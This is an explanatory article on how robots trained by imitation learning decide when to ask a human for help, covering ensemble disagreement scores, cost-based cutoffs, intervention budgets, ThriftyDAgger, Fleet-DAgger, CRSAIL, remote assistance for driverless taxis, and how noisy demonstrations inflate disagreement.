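# Setting Disagreement Thresholds Against Human Intervention Budgets

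## What a disagreement threshold decides and what it costs

A disagreement threshold determines when a robot, or another agent that learned its behaviour from data, stops acting alone and asks a person for help. The agent runs several versions of its control program on the same situation and asks for help when their proposed actions differ by more than the threshold. Researchers have developed the idea mainly in imitation learning, the branch of robotics in which machines learn tasks by copying human demonstrations. If the threshold is too low, the robot asks for help it doesn't need, and if it is too high, the robot can fail without anyone supervising it.

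### From demonstrations to a disagreement score

A policy is a function that takes what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, and returns an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record a person doing the task and train a neural network to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. Small errors carry the robot into states the person never visited, where the network has to extrapolate because the recordings contain no examples.

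Engineers can detect extrapolation with an ensemble. They train several policies on the same demonstrations, giving each one different random starting weights and its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the recorded data. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a current recipe with five policies, each trained for 2,000 passes over a sample as large as the original dataset. After that much training, all five fit the demonstrations closely, but their outputs still differ on inputs unlike the demonstrations.

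Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used ten networks in this way and gave the variance of their actions the name "doubt". The learner could act only while doubt stayed below a limit set by hand and its action stayed close to the expert's. An action usually has several components, for example movement along each axis, and Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, reduced them to a single number by computing the variance of each component across the policies and then averaging over components. For K policies and an action with d components, the disagreement score in state s is

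u(s) = (1/d) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ (aₖᵢ(s) − āᵢ(s))²

where aₖᵢ is component i of the action that policy k proposes and āᵢ is the average of that component over all K policies.

Suppose three policies each propose a movement in centimetres, forward and sideways. In a familiar state they propose (2.0, 0.0), (2.1, 0.1) and (1.9, −0.1). The averages are 2.0 and 0.0, and each component has a variance of about 0.0067. The score is the average of the two variances, so it is also about 0.0067. In an unfamiliar state they propose (2.0, 1.5), (0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.0). The averages are 1.0 and 0.0, the variances are 0.5 and 1.5, and the score is 1.0, about 150 times as high. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would continue in the first state and ask for help in the second.

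Treating disagreement as a sign of danger assumes that states unlike the demonstrations are closer to failure. Menda and colleagues reasoned that this is probably so because experts avoid failure. That will often be true, but Hoque and colleagues pointed out that tasks can have bottlenecks, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth, which every demonstration passes through and which tolerate very little error. At these bottlenecks, the policies can agree and the robot can still fail.

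Disagreement also has more than one cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, so more demonstrations would reduce it. Aleatoric noise remains however much data one collects, as when two demonstrators grasp the same cup differently. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that this noise can be high for a while even in runs that succeed.

### Four outcomes

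A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. With a threshold set, every run has one of four outcomes. A run that would have failed without help is a caught failure if the robot requests help in time and a missed failure if it doesn't. A run that would have succeeded without help is a false alarm if the robot requests help and a correct silence if it doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of failures that trigger a request, and specificity is the share of successes that don't.

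The table below applies three thresholds to ten invented runs, listed by the highest disagreement score that each one reached.

| Highest score | Result without help | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | success | correct silence | correct silence | correct silence |
| 0.08 | success | correct silence | correct silence | correct silence |
| 0.12 | success | false alarm | correct silence | correct silence |
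| 0.15 | failure | caught | missed | missed |
| 0.20 | success | false alarm | correct silence | correct silence |
| 0.30 | success | false alarm | correct silence | correct silence |
| 0.45 | failure | caught | caught | missed |
| 0.60 | success | false alarm | false alarm | correct silence |
| 0.80 | failure | caught | caught | caught |
| 1.10 | failure | caught | caught | caught |
| Sensitivity | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
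| Specificity | | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.70 removes all four false alarms but adds two missed failures. No threshold classifies every run correctly, because one failure scored 0.15 and one success scored 0.60. Within that overlap, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A score that better separated failures from successes would shrink the overlap.

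The highest score in a run matters because one brief spike is enough to trigger a request, and long runs have more chances to produce one. Researchers differ on when an alarm counts as detecting a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) counts an alarm at any step of a failed run and separately measures how early it came. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), which compares disagreement among three policies with other scores, counts only a score above the threshold at or after the point where an annotator marked the start of the failure. Sensitivities measured under the two conventions are not comparable, and neither convention shows that a person would have had time to intervene.

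Sensitivity and specificity also leave out how often the policy fails. When failures are rare, most requests to the people on call are needless, even at a specificity of 90%. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports simulated tests in which a policy called π0.5 failed in 58 of 1,936 runs, while 9.7% of the successful runs raised an alarm, giving about 182 false alarms. Even if the detector had caught all 58 failures, about three quarters of its alarms would have been false. Another policy in the same comparison failed in about 231 of 738 runs and produced only about 48 false alarms at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

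### When a request is worth its price

Which of the thresholds in the table is best depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the run fails if the robot carries on alone. A failure costs C, a request costs c, and a person who receives the request prevents the failure with probability h. Carrying on costs pC on average. Asking costs c for certain and leaves a failure probability of p(1 − h), so its average cost is c + p(1 − h)C. Asking is cheaper when

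c + p(1 − h)C < pC, which simplifies to p > c/(hC).

With C = 100, c = 2 and h = 0.8, the cutoff is 2/80, or 2.5%. At a failure probability of 1%, the expected cost is 1 for carrying on and 2.2 for asking. At 10%, it is 10 for carrying on and 4 for asking. The cutoff is low because a failure costs fifty times as much as a request, so most requests can be false alarms even under the optimal rule.

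The rule is related to one that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version: if declining costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8. This is the formula above with C = 1, c = 0.2 and h = 1, where h is 1 because a refusal is assumed to always prevent the error. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that operators must be able to adjust the threshold as stakes rise. If the cost of a failure rises from 100 to 1,000, the cutoff should drop from 2.5% to 0.25%, even if the robot has not changed.

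People are less dependable than h = 1 implies, and a wrong answer can do further harm. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a simulated robot that has already failed once and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask someone for the cause. A wrong repair adds a cost of 10, and a question costs 3. The answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. The risk of a wrong answer adds an expected 0.5, so asking costs 3.5 in total. Because an answer replaces the robot's own diagnosis 85% of the time, the robot should ask when its diagnosis has more than a 3.5/8.5 chance of being wrong, or about 41%. If a question costs 1, the cutoff falls to about 18%. At 6 it rises to about 76%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. None of the six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested changed how often it asked in step with the cost of a question.

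The value of h depends on the person and can change within minutes. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a user study of *MICoBot*, a robot that negotiates with a person over who does which part of a task. In one case, two refusals in a row lowered the robot's estimate of the probability that the person would help to 0.05. The estimate rose to 0.8 after the robot explained that it could not use scissors and the person accepted two requests. With the costs used above, that rise would lower the cutoff from 40% to 2.5%. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) avoids a separate h by having a navigating robot predict the outcome if it continues alone and the outcome if a person assists. The difference between these predictions replaces the term hpC.

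A robot that fails often may still gain nothing from asking for help. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded every attempt of a small robot arm that moves a cube into a tray and back, then replayed a cost rule on the records. The rule called for a reset only if the expected gain in success, valued at 50 seconds of robot time per success, exceeded the weighted value of the 8.8 seconds a person needed. None of the ten decision points met that condition, even when human time counted for a twentieth as much as robot time. The arm had succeeded in 8 of 13 placements attempted right after a failed one, about its usual rate, so a reset offered no expected gain. The sample is small, and the rule has not been run on the arm.

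### A budget is a price

Operators often don't know what a request costs, but they do know how many they can answer. An intervention budget, the amount of human help available, adds an extra price λ to each request, so the cutoff becomes (c + λ)/(hC). Suppose the 2.5% cutoff produces 30 requests a day, the staff can handle 10, and raising the cutoff to 10% brings the number down to 10. Then (2 + λ)/80 = 0.10, so λ = 6. This is also the most the operator should pay for the capacity to answer one more request.

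Every budget therefore implies an exchange rate between missed failures and requests. At the 2.5% cutoff, the least urgent requests prevent one failure per 50 requests, which matches a failure cost of 100 and a request cost of 2. At the 10% cutoff, they prevent one per 12.5. An operator who thinks preventing a failure is worth 50 requests, but whose budget sets the rate at 12.5, has too few staff. A quota that the robot must always use up can instead produce too many requests. If it lowers the cutoff to 1%, λ is −1.2, and some requests cost more than they save.

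The derivation assumes the robot must ask for help now or not at all. A real robot can often wait and ask later, so an early request is worth less than the formula suggests, unless the delay would make the failure irreversible.

### Why a raw score is not enough

The rule needs a probability of failure, but a disagreement score measures the spread of actions in the controller's units, such as squared centimetres. Kobayashi (2026) observes in *CubeDAgger* that a threshold on an ensemble's spread is hard to design because the size of the spread is unknown in advance, even after engineers normalise the actions. Kobayashi therefore adds a constraint during training that keeps the policies' deviations from the expert's action within a chosen limit. This gives the score a known scale but does not make it a probability.

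Past runs can be used to convert a score into a probability of failure. In the table above, three of the four runs that scored over 0.40 failed, which suggests a 75% chance of failure at such scores for a policy that fails in four runs out of ten. That chance depends on the policy's overall failure rate, which can vary widely. On the same 2,406 test runs, *SAFECAST* (2026) reports failure rates of 35.7% for one policy and 71.1% for another. If a threshold had a sensitivity of 3 in 4 and a specificity of 5 in 6 for both, 71% of the first policy's requests would correspond to real failures, compared with 92% of the second's. A single policy's failure rate can change just as much when its surroundings change. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), success on a set of simulated tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.34 when the researchers perturbed the camera. A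 conversion from score to probability fitted before such a change may be badly wrong after it.

In some settings, the disagreement score has no useful relation to failure. Pathak and Krishna tested disagreement across repeated answers from the same model as a signal for when to ask for help. It recovered none of the savings that a robot would make by asking in exactly the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Their models were small and diagnosed failures rather than moving an arm, so the result does not carry over directly to ensembles of policies. Still, someone has to check how the score relates to failure before using it to budget for interventions.

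A score that only ranks situations correctly is enough to allocate a fixed budget, because the operator can send help to the highest-scoring situations first. The ranking does not show whether the lowest-ranked request within the budget was worth making. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from ranked scores on held-out cases, can limit an error rate without estimating p, but it does not weigh that error against the human effort a request requires.

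### What the budget counts

A budget per step limits the share of control steps at which the robot requests an intervention. Hoque and colleagues set this budget at 1% for a simulated robot that had to thread a ring over a peg. With the trained policy, successful runs averaged 1.35 interventions over about 106 steps, close to the target. But people controlled 21.3 of those steps, a fifth of the run, because each intervention lasted about 16 steps. The *ThriftyDAgger* paper defines the burden on the person as the number of interventions times the sum of switching delay and intervention length. If each switch took 10 steps, the burden here would be about 35 steps per run.

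The same 1% allows one request in a run of 100 steps and ten in a run of 1,000, so an operator who measures work in completed jobs may prefer a budget per run. But a limit on requests per run doesn't account for how long the help takes. Telrandhe and Sharma compared a rule that called a person only when the cube was out of reach with one that also called after two failures in a row. Interventions per success doubled, from 0.14 to 0.29, while human time per success rose from 2.3 to 10.4 seconds. Most of the added time came from cubes knocked out of reach, including one repair of 130 seconds, and only 0.8 seconds came from the stops that the second rule added. A budget in minutes of human time would reflect the length of such a repair, which a count of requests would treat like any other.

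The last kind of budget is the number of people on call. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) models a small group of people supervising a much larger fleet of robots. Each person can help only one robot at a time and must stay with it for a minimum period. The system ranks the robots by priority, which can be their ensemble variance, and sends whoever is free to the highest-ranked robot without help, so a robot above the threshold may still have to wait.

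Driverless taxis work under this kind of limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. There is no public figure for how often the vehicles call them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants step in.

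A surge in requests can overwhelm a fixed staff even when the average rate is acceptable. If each request took one minute to handle and each of 3,000 vehicles made one an hour, 50 requests would arrive per minute and 70 people could keep up. At two an hour, the queue would grow by 30 every minute. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and they all met the same problem at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog, and delayed responses that in some cases added to the congestion. In the cost rule, a queue lowers h, because late help prevents less, and raises λ, because each request delays the others. Both changes raise the right cutoff just when more vehicles are making requests. Waymo responded by giving the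 cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests.

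## ThriftyDAgger: a threshold computed from a request budget

ThriftyDAgger lets an operator specify how often a robot may ask for help and computes the threshold from that figure. Its predecessor, EnsembleDAgger, used two hand-set limits, one on the variance of the ensemble's actions and one on their distance from the expert's. Menda and colleagues tested EnsembleDAgger on a simulated running robot with variance limits from 0.02 to 0.5 and distance limits from 0.2 to 5.0, but acknowledged that they had no method for choosing among these values.

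In one of their experiments, on a simulated pendulum, they used something close to a budget. They fixed the share of the state space in which the learner could act, and before each run they searched for the limits that produced that share. They considered this intractable for tasks with more dimensions or an inconsistent expert. ThriftyDAgger counts only the states that the robot has visited, so a similar calculation takes little compute.

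EnsembleDAgger's results depended heavily on the distance limit in Kobayashi's simulations, which fixed the spread limit at 0.1. With a distance limit of 1, the learner often departed from the expert's actions and performance during training dropped sharply. With a limit of 0.1, the system nearly always used the expert's action and performance held up, but the trained policy handled disturbances less well. Kobayashi also used the limit of 1 on a real four-legged robot that scoops up balls with a net. The learner kept control early in each run, the operator exaggerated commands to regain it, and the sudden switches caused collisions with walls.

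Good limits for one task may also be poor for another. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, tuned EnsembleDAgger separately for three simulated tasks, looking for the fewest requests with which most training runs still reached expert level. They chose variance limits of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which required the expert to label about 10%, 54% and 86% of the steps, respectively.

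In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) measured how much human help a robot arm used when inserting a table leg into one of two holes. With an EnsembleDAgger baseline, people controlled an average of 26% of the steps in a run, compared with 5% for a calibrated method that asks for physical help only when a vision-language model rejects all ten sampled plans. Each verbal question to the user counted as one step. Yuan and colleagues say the baseline asks for help whenever disagreement exceeds a threshold, but they don't give the threshold's value, so the difference may be due as much to the threshold as to the disagreement score. A higher threshold would have reduced the 26%, but might have caused more failures.

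### From a budget to two thresholds

ThriftyDAgger also starts with an ensemble. For the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues trained five policies on 30 demonstrations containing 2,687 recorded actions. Their novelty score is the disagreement score defined earlier. They added a risk score because disagreement can miss bottlenecks.

The risk score comes from a separate network, Q, which estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from state s if it takes action a and then follows its own policy. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a). Engineers must supply a test for whether a state counts as success. In training, the target for Q is 1 in a goal state, and in any other state it is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state. High estimates therefore spread backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it. The factor of 0.9999 has little effect, since over 175 steps it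 lowers the value of a guaranteed success from 1 to about 0.98.

The operator then chooses α, the desired share of steps at which the robot asks for help. The system sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the relevant scores for all states that the robot's policy has visited so far. With α = 0.01 and 2,000 visited states, 20 states lie above the disagreement threshold and 20 lie above the risk threshold. The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold. After every run, the system retrains the policies on the enlarged data and recomputes the thresholds. The operator doesn't need to know the scores' units, which removes one of the difficulties with raw scores, but the threshold still doesn't correspond to any particular probability of failure.

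The rule for returning control to the robot is stricter. While a person is in control, the system can compare the robot's proposed action directly with the person's, so it no longer needs to use the ensemble to estimate whether the state is familiar. The robot resumes only when the squared difference between the two actions is below its average on states the person has visited and risk is below the median for states the robot has visited. An intervention can therefore start when risk enters the top 1%, but it cannot end until risk falls into the lower half. This gap prevents control from switching back and forth when a score hovers around the threshold, but it also makes interventions longer.

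Hoque and colleagues accepted longer interventions because of how they measured the burden on the person. In symbols, the definition given earlier is

B = C(L + I)

where C is the expected number of interventions in a run, L is the switching delay and I is the intervention length, both in steps. They wanted to keep B under a limit but found it hard to optimise directly, so they limited C instead. If L is much larger than I, the two come to nearly the same thing.

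In successful training runs on the peg task, ThriftyDAgger had a lower burden than LazyDAgger only if switching took more than about 52 steps (L > 52). ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions, for a burden of 0.88L + 43.6. LazyDAgger, an earlier system that asks for help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's, averaged 1.46 interventions and 13.2 human actions, for a burden of 1.46L + 13.2. SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions, so ThriftyDAgger had a lower burden than SafeDAgger if switching took more than about 8 steps.

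### What the tests found

For the peg task, Hoque and colleagues set α at 0.01 and trained for 10,000 steps, in runs of at most 175 steps. The trained policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. HG-DAgger, in which a person watches throughout and decides when to take over, produced a policy that succeeded in 57. With a person on call, ThriftyDAgger completed 20 of 20 runs, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger. Twenty runs is a small test, since a system that fails one run in eight would still have about a 7% chance of completing all 20.

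Some of ThriftyDAgger's lead in autonomous success may come from extra data. Subtracting the initial demonstrations from the published totals leaves 4,153 human actions collected during its training, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger and 996 for LazyDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues also removed each score in turn, and autonomous success on the peg task dropped to 49 of 100 in both cases. With a person on call, the version that used only disagreement completed 18 of 20 runs and the version that used only risk completed 12. On a harder task, stacking one block on another, the full system succeeded alone in 52 of 100 runs, disagreement alone in 31 and risk alone in 8. The amount of data does not explain the gap between the two single-score versions, because the risk-only version had collected more than twice as many human actions. Disagreement seems to have been the more useful trigger, although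 each version trained its own policy, so the test doesn't isolate the triggers.

The system also worked on a physical surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. The robot's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with a person on call, who received six requests in total.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. Between requests they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. A chime sounded at each request, and robots that requested help while the person was busy waited in a queue. Each session lasted 350 steps.

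| System | Requests or takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no game | not reported |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. It also kept almost exactly to a 1% request rate, with 7.9 requests over 793 robot-controlled steps. Yet the person was operating a robot in 179 of the 350 steps, just over half the session. One person could look after three robots and still have time for something else, but could not have looked after six.

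### What a 1% budget controls

The budget applies to each trigger separately. Hoque and colleagues report that disagreement caused switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, and they describe both as approximately within the budget. The rates sum to 1.94%, nearly twice α. If each threshold is exceeded at 1% of steps, the robot requests help at between 1% and 2% of steps, depending on how often the two coincide. An operator who wants a combined limit of 1% can set both thresholds at the 0.995 quantile.

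The 1.94% is more than twice the rate in the main results, where 0.88 interventions in about 104 steps works out at 0.85%. Those results cover only successful runs, but including the failed runs barely changes the rate, at 84 requests in 10,000 steps, or 0.84%. Counting only the steps when the robot was in control, and so could request help, explains more of the difference. There were 5,847 such steps, which gives a rate of 1.44%. The remaining half a percentage point would be explained if about a third of the requests crossed both thresholds and counted towards both rates, but Hoque and colleagues give no breakdown that would confirm this.

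With α set at 1% for all three tasks, the totals show how far the request rate and the human workload can drift from the budget.

| Task | All steps | Requests | Requests per step | Requests per step under robot control | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and peg | 10,000 | 84 | 0.84% | 1.44% | 42% |
| Block stacking | 10,000 | 153 | 1.53% | 2.64% | 42% |
| Cable routing | 1,500 | 27 | 1.80% | 2.34% | 23% |

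Two of the tasks exceeded even the 2% that two triggers should allow. Each threshold is a quantile of scores from past states, but the policy changes after every run and keeps reaching new ones. The way the system stores data may add to the problem. In the published pseudocode, a state that triggers a request goes into the human's data, not the robot's. If the system computed thresholds only from steps the robot completed under supervision, it would leave out the highest scores each time, and the threshold would gradually fall. The system also collects practice runs without a supervisor, which put some of those high scores back.

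The last column matters most for staffing. The trained peg policy already needed a person for a fifth of each successful run, and during training the share was twice as high: people supplied 43.6 of about 104 actions, at about 50 steps per intervention. If r is the number of requests per step under robot control and I is the average length of an intervention, the share of steps under human control is

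rI / (1 + rI)

For the peg task, r = 0.0144 and I = 49.4, which gives 42% human control. Reducing this to 1% with interventions of the same length would require an r of about 0.0002, or one request for every 4,900 steps the robot controls. An operator could also shorten interventions by relaxing the rule for handing back control. Hoque and colleagues note that replacing the median with a different quantile would do this, but they did not test how the results change with either setting.

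### From steps to runs

An operator with a budget per run has to convert the step rate into a run rate. If every step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a request, the chance of at least one request in a run of 175 steps would be

1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.83

An α of 1% would interrupt five runs out of six. To keep requests to one run in ten, α would have to be about 0.06%.

However, scores at neighbouring steps are correlated. A robot that is in an unfamiliar position now will probably still be in one a tenth of a second later, so high scores come in clusters. Suppose each cluster lasts ten steps. The threshold is still exceeded at 1% of steps, but a 175-step run now contains an average of 0.175 clusters instead of 1.75 isolated crossings, and only about 16% of runs contain a cluster. At the extreme, if the score stayed constant within each run, 1% of runs would be above the threshold throughout,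 and the robot would never request help in the other 99%.

Correlation can also spread the high scores evenly across runs, with one or two in each, if every run has to pass through the same difficult moment, such as fitting the ring over the peg. Nearly every run then triggers a request, even though the average is still 1% of steps.

The peg results look more like this second pattern. Hoque and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 interventions per run for the trained policy, with a standard deviation of 0.66, which is possible only if at least four runs in five included a request. On the cable task, the same α led to six requests in 15 runs, so at least nine runs had none. An operator cannot tell from α alone which of these to expect. The operator could find out directly by counting the share of past runs whose highest score exceeded the threshold, provided the robot made those runs without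 help, because an intervention cuts a cluster short and changes the rest of the run.

### The same rate for good and bad policies

A quantile depends only on how scores rank against one another, not on how often the robot fails. If two policies each complete 1,000 runs of 100 steps and α is 1%, each has 1,000 steps above its disagreement threshold. If one policy fails in 20 runs and the other in 600, the first will produce mostly false alarms, while the second may make too few requests to cover its failures, especially if the high scores cluster in a few runs.

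Recomputing the threshold keeps the request rate fixed even when the robot changes. If further training halved every disagreement score, the quantile over new states would also halve, and the robot would still ask for help at 1% of steps. If a damaged gripper doubled every score, the threshold would eventually double too, and the robot would return to asking at 1% of steps even though it needed much more help. ThriftyDAgger adapts more slowly because it keeps old states in the calculation. A steady rate suits an operator with a fixed number of staff, but the operator must still decide when to change the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower α at night, when fewer people are available, and after training, when the policy is better.

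Firouzkouhi and colleagues chose to let the rate fall. Their system, CRSAIL, published in December 2025, replaces disagreement with distance from the expert's data. It scores each state the robot visits by the distance to the fifth-nearest state the expert has labelled. A state with many labelled states nearby scores low even if the robot's policies disagree there. After a run ends, CRSAIL asks the expert what the right action would have been in each high-scoring state. The expert doesn't have to respond in real time, but also can't rescue a run that is going wrong.

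CRSAIL sets its threshold with conformal prediction. The initial policy makes some practice runs, which give N calibration scores. The system sorts them from lowest to highest and takes the score at position

m = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 scores and α = 0.05, m is 190. The reason for N + 1 is that a new score, if exchangeable with the old ones, is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions that the combined list would have. The chance that it falls no higher than the 190th calibration score is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%, and the chance of a request is at most 5%. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

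The bound requires exchangeability, which Firouzkouhi and colleagues say they don't have, because states within a run are correlated and the policy changes as it learns. They treat 1 − α as an idealised reference and use α to raise or lower the number of requests. Even if the guarantee were valid, it would cover only how often the robot asks and would not limit missed failures.

They also decided against recalibrating the threshold. When they recomputed it during training, the request rate stayed roughly constant, for the reason given above. With a single threshold fixed at the start, the robot asks often at first and less often as the labelled data covers more of the states it visits. On a double-pendulum balancing task, α was 0.93, so the initial policy would have asked at about 93% of steps. The expert labelled only about 3.4% of steps over all of training, so an operator could not have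 predicted the eventual workload from α.

In the same experiments, ThriftyDAgger came close to its target on two of the three tasks and far exceeded it on the other. With targets of 10%, 40% and 25%, the expert labelled about 9.8%, 64.5% and 27.6% of steps. CRSAIL needed roughly a third as many labels as the earlier method that used the fewest on the double pendulum, and about half as many on a cylinder-pushing task. On the third task, a hopping robot, it needed a third more than ThriftyDAgger. The expert there usually fell after a few hops, so its data included states close to failure, and being near that data did not indicate safety. All the experts were trained controllers in simulation, and the robots' states consisted of 9 to 23 numbers, which makes distance much easier to measure than it is with camera images.

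### When only a few people are on call

To convert a request rate into a number of staff, you need to know how long interventions last. If 100 robots each ask for help at 1% of the steps they control, interventions that last 5 steps occupy about 5 people on average, while interventions that last 50 steps, as on the peg task, occupy about 33. With ten people on call, the same threshold would leave half the staff idle in the first case and most requests unanswered in the second.

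*Fleet-DAgger* starts from the number of people instead, but the version that ranks robots by ensemble variance still has a threshold. A robot below the threshold gets a priority of zero and receives no help, even when someone is free, unless it has stopped with a fault. If 25 robots are above the threshold and ten people are available, the ten robots with the highest scores get help, so the effective threshold is the tenth-highest score in the fleet at that moment. It rises when many robots have high scores and falls when few do, though the minimum time per intervention delays the adjustment. The effective threshold resembles the extra penalty that a budget adds to each request, except that it changes from step to step.

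The ranking can use more than disagreement. The version that worked best, C.U.R., normally puts robots that have stopped with a fault first, then those with high uncertainty, then those with a high estimated risk of a fault. Early in training it leaves stopped robots where they are, on the reasoning that demonstrations teach a poor policy more than resets do. Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten people for 10,000 steps on three tasks and measured success per unit of human time. C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. It also completed more tasks than an alternative that assigned help at random, with a threshold chosen to use about as much human time, so which robots received help mattered as well as how much help they received.

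The simulated people were trained controllers who could switch between robots instantly, so the simulation understates the time that frequent reassignment would take. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, C.U.R. still came first, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues attribute the small margin partly to the human demonstrators, who often chose arbitrarily among several equally good ways to push a block. This made the robots' uncertainty high in places where they didn't need help.

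## How noisy data makes models disagree

Inconsistent demonstrations can affect any ensemble the way they affected the robot arms in *Fleet-DAgger*. Disagreement depends on both the amount and the consistency of the training data near a state, and a threshold on the disagreement score does not distinguish between the two.

### Noise in a linear model

Linear regression shows the effect exactly. Suppose the correct action is a weighted sum of the state's features, with true weights β, and each recorded action equals the correct one plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the recorded states, y the recorded actions and ε the noise in them. Least squares estimates the weights as

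β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The prediction in a state x is xᵀβ̂. If demonstrators recorded the same states again, only the noise term would change, so the variance of the prediction across such datasets is

Var(xᵀβ̂) = σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

A large ensemble would show this much disagreement if each member had its own dataset. The factor xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, called the leverage of x, depends only on x and the recorded states. It is large when x is unlike those states, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Disagreement is the leverage times the noise variance σ², so tripling σ multiplies disagreement by nine with the same amount of data.

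If all n demonstrations come from one state, the leverage is 1/n and the variance is σ²/n. With 100 demonstrations, the variance is 0.01 cm² when σ is 1 cm and 0.09 cm² when σ is 3 cm. The larger variance is about what 11 demonstrations would give with a σ of 1 cm, and reducing it to 0.01 cm² would take 900 demonstrations at the same noise level. The variance is epistemic in that more data reduces it, but its scale depends on the aleatoric noise.

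Noise can also raise disagreement in states where nobody behaved inconsistently, because a model uses the same weights to make predictions in every state. Suppose a straight line is fitted to 50 demonstrations at one end of a table and 50 at the other. Tripling the noise's standard deviation σ at just one end makes the variance of the prediction at the midpoint five times as large.

### From linear regression to neural networks

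Neural ensembles fit this picture only partly, because their members usually share one dataset. In a standard deep ensemble, the networks differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights and the order of the training data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also resampled the training data, and separated the disagreement caused by resampling from the disagreement caused by seeds. On four classification tasks, covering photographs, skin lesions and news articles, resampling caused on average 0.21 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as seeds did. The regression formula describes the disagreement caused by resampling, so it applies most directly to ensembles whose members each have their own bootstrap sample.

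Disagreement due to seeds need not depend on noise at all. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analysed linear models with more weights than data points, trained until they fit the data exactly. Across seeds, their predictions in state x have variance

α²‖Px‖²

where α is the spread of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training data. Noise in a shared dataset would shift every model's prediction by the same amount and leave the variance unchanged. Simulated ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Disagreement in this case does point to unfamiliar states, but its size is an accident of training: doubling α quadruples every score. A fixed threshold would not adjust to that.

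If each network is trained on its own bootstrap sample and fits it exactly, it also fits the noise in that sample, so the noise affects disagreement again. Real ensembles fall between these cases. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary? (2022)* found that, among inputs on which single models were about equally uncertain, ensemble variance was not reliably higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The paper therefore advises caution in using ensembles to tell apart the sources of uncertainty.

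### Several valid actions

Noise in demonstrations often comes from people choosing different correct actions, rather than from random error around a single one. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on either side, and half the demonstrators move it 2 cm forward and 2 cm left while the other half move it 2 cm forward and 2 cm right.

A policy trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the demonstrated actions, which is straight ahead. With enough demonstrations, all five policies in the ensemble agree on that action, and the robot hits the obstacle without asking for help. Policies that can represent separate options usually choose one. If each of the five picks a side at random, the chance that they all pick the same side is 1 in 16. Otherwise they split four to one, which gives a disagreement score of 1.28, or three to two, which gives 1.92. Both scores exceed the 1.0 for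 the unfamiliar state in the first section's example, even though any of the five actions would succeed.

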